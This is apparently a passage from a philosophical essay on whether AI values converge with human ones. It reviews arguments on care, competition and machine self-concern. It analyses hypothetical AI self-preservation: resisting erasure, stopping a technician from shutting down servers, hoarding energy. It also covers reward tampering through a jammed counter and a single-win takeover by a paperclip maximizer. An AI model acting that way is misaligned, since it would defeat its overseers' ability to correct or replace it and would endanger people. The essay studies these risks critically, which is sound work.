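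An agent therefore had to give weight to another agent's state as well as sense it. The weight needed in the simplest experiment can be calculated from an agent's drive, which is about 3.00 when it is hungry and 0.05 when it is fed, a difference of 2.95. If a fed Possessor gives weight w to a hungry Partner's drive, it gains w × 2.95 by feeding the Partner. It also takes a 10% risk of going hungry itself, an expected loss of 0.295. A Possessor that looks one step ahead should share only if w is more than 0.1.

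The researchers chose the value of w, and nothing in the Possessor's concern for itself determined it. If they had set w to −0.5, the Possessor would have been better off when its Partner was hungry. It would still have been just as sensitive to the Partner's condition, and its cognitive light cone would have been just as wide.

The selfish Possessor had one reason to share, since the run ended for both agents if the Partner starved. But a well-fed Possessor lost nothing when the run ended, because its reward depended only on changes in energy. An agent that valued its own survival, and knew it would die with its Partner, would have fed the Partner to stay alive. A machine that relied on people for electricity and repairs would have the same reason to look after them, but only while it needed them.

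### Would a more human machine share human values?

Cannon first argues that a being's values depend on what is relevant to it, and therefore on what kind of being it is. In his second argument, he adds that similar beings share values and concludes that an AI similar enough to people would share theirs. He suggests giving it four features of human life: a body, a place in a natural and social environment, tools that extend what it can do, and a precarious existence it has to maintain. The aim is for the machine to see the same problem people do. If it were asked to solve climate change, it would ideally understand why getting rid of everyone is not a solution.

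The first argument is valid, but the second needs more than the first provides. A being's values could depend on its upbringing, history and luck as well as its kind, and a small difference in kind might make a large difference in values. Cannon accepts that similarity guarantees nothing. He also mentions that a machine more like a person might lose some of the advantages of a tireless one.

Sharing a value can also cause conflict. Two people who both want to cure malaria can work together because they want the same outcome. Two shipwrecked people with one life jacket both value survival, but each wants to be the one who survives. Self-concern is always about the agent that has it. If designers gave a machine a human kind of self-concern, its values would become more like ours, but it would also have a new reason to oppose us.

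### Caring about the patient, not the heartbeat

In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician Spivak (2026) suggests that caring changes how an agent pursues a goal. He imagines a computer put in charge of a patient and told that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would realise that the sound no longer meant anything and rush to check on them.

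Spivak takes caring about something to mean seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and staying faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". A person who cares keeps checking how the thing is really doing, and changes the measure or the goal if it turns out to be wrong. Spivak thinks today's computers don't do this, but he expects someone to invent machines that do eventually.

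A machine that cared about people in this way would be much safer than one that took every instruction literally. But Spivak doesn't think care is the same as goodness. His example is Hitler, who cared about creating a Germany without Jews. Spivak adds that Hitler could never have achieved what he was aiming at, because Jews were not what was holding Germany back. That did not protect the people he murdered. Harmful care can also rest on an accurate understanding. People who clear a forest to grow soya may know exactly what they are destroying and get the farm they wanted.

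Spivak's account therefore seems to restrict how an agent holds its goals much more than which goals it has. An AIXI connected to a paperclip counter would be satisfied if the counter jammed on a high number. A machine that cared about paperclips in Spivak's sense would notice the fault and go back to making paperclips. This second machine would be more dangerous, because nobody could satisfy it with a false reading.

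Paperclips may be something an AI can care about, even though it is hard to say what a good life for a paperclip would be. Spivak's examples of things one can care about include the impact of an algorithm, and he imagines an AI that cares for the servers it runs on. A paperclip factory can do well or badly in much the same way as a server.

### What competition might favour

Competition could narrow the range of goals even among agents that began with very different ones. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) accepts that strange minds are possible and rejects the rationalist's hope that intelligence leads to human morality. But lumpenspace argues that when agents improve themselves and compete in a complicated world, those that value intelligence and keep their options open should tend to outlast those with narrow goals.

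Part of the argument is that a narrow goal is hard to keep. A paperclip maker would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to reject changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable, while competing with rivals that had to do neither. The essay's main example of goals that broadened is human history, in which old primate urges to explore and gain status have led people to build rockets and ruin their lives over chess.

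This argument doesn't affect Bostrom's thesis, because an agent can be possible without winning any competition. Jessica Taylor, whose work lumpenspace draws on, points out that "could in principle" may mean only that an agent exists for every combination of goal and intelligence, while some combinations are much more likely than others.

The effort of keeping a narrow goal doesn't refute Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis either. He compared an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake with people whom aliens pay to make them. Those people would also have to keep track of what counted as a paperclip as their physics improved, so the effort comes from the task and not from the agent's motive. A rival that cared only about becoming more intelligent might outcompete both the agent and the paid people, but it would be doing a different task.

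Whether competition favours intelligence is also uncertain. Thinking uses energy, so selection should remove thinking that doesn't bring enough benefit to justify the energy it uses. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and that small agents able to copy themselves quickly and with few resources might beat much cleverer ones by being fast, numerous and varied.

For lumpenspace, the crux is that a machine with a stupid goal, such as making paperclips, might need to win only once, by gaining control of everything before any wiser rival appeared. In reply, lumpenspace argues that keeping control would be hard work, because the machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. The machine would have to stay intelligent to do this work, but the argument doesn't explain why it would have to stop wanting paperclips.

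Even if the argument about competition is right, it offers people little comfort. Lumpenspace says that a real superintelligence might be utterly indifferent to whether people survive, and expects it to use the stars to increase its own capacity rather than to make paperclips. Losing their sunlight would harm people on Earth about as much whether the machine used it to think or to make paperclips.

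### A machine with something to lose

Final self-concern could bring a machine into conflict with people even if they agreed about everything else. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic machine wants patients to recover and also values its own existence for its own sake. Its engineers find a fault that they can fix only by erasing the machine and installing another. If the machine protected itself only as a means to helping patients, it would agree once the engineers convinced it that the replacement was better. Because it also values its own existence, it could be convinced of this and still have a reason to resist.

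Bruiger thinks an agent that maintains itself would treat an instruction to fetch coffee as "merely a request it honors or not". He considers raising such a machine like a child, so that it learns the values of the people around it. But he sees no guarantee that it would keep those values once it could think for itself, especially if it could think better than its teachers. Its teachers would find it hard to judge the values it chose instead.

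*The paradox of autonomy* (2008) gives another reason to expect trouble. Engineers care about a machine's outputs, whereas an autonomous system tries to control its inputs. For example, a driver turns the wheel by different amounts in different winds to keep the same view of the road ahead. If a passenger insisted on a fixed wheel angle, the driver would have to give up that view to comply. The paper concludes that people will eventually be unable to instruct truly autonomous machines as they instruct ordinary ones.

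The kind of care Spivak describes would make such a machine especially stubborn. He points out that bodily feelings are hard to override because animals that could easily ignore hunger or pain did not survive. He thinks that for an AI to care about its servers, their decline would have to bother it, and fixing them would have to be the easiest way to relieve the discomfort. A technician who came to switch the servers off would presumably bother it as a failing disk would, and stopping the technician might be the easiest way to relieve that discomfort.

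A machine that had to maintain itself would also need a steady supply of energy and spare parts. A machine with a full battery has no immediate use for more power, but one that wanted to survive the next thousand years would have a reason to keep reserves, and it could always be a little safer with more. Even if each machine used only one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, a million of them would need the entire output of a large nuclear reactor. Paperclip makers with the same goal could shut some of themselves down to save power, but machines that each valued their own existence would have a reason to compete with one another as well as with people.

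A machine's self-concern would give people some leverage over it. A machine that wants to go on existing would benefit from a reliable power supply and could be harmed in a fight. People already manage to live beside billions of other self-concerned beings, partly through trade, law and the threat of punishment. These work best when neither side can simply take what it wants, so they would offer much less protection against a machine far more powerful than everyone else.

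Some researchers want to build self-concern into machines. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, proposes it as a direction for AI with a body, because the tasks designers now set have no relevance for the machine itself. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) recommends that people and machines treat each other with mutual respect, without either serving the other. If a machine could fare well or badly, erasing it might wrong it. People would then have a moral reason to hesitate before correcting it, in addition to the practical difficulty of doing so.

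Bruiger draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody should build an AI that acts on its own behalf. He would limit AI to tools for particular tasks and systems that people consult for advice. This limit would sacrifice capability only if the survival reading is true. In that case, tools without self-concern could never handle open-ended problems, and people would have to choose between highly capable machines and machines with no stake of their own in resisting correction. If the reading is false, designers could build highly capable machines that had no such stake, so they would not need to take on the risks of self-concern.
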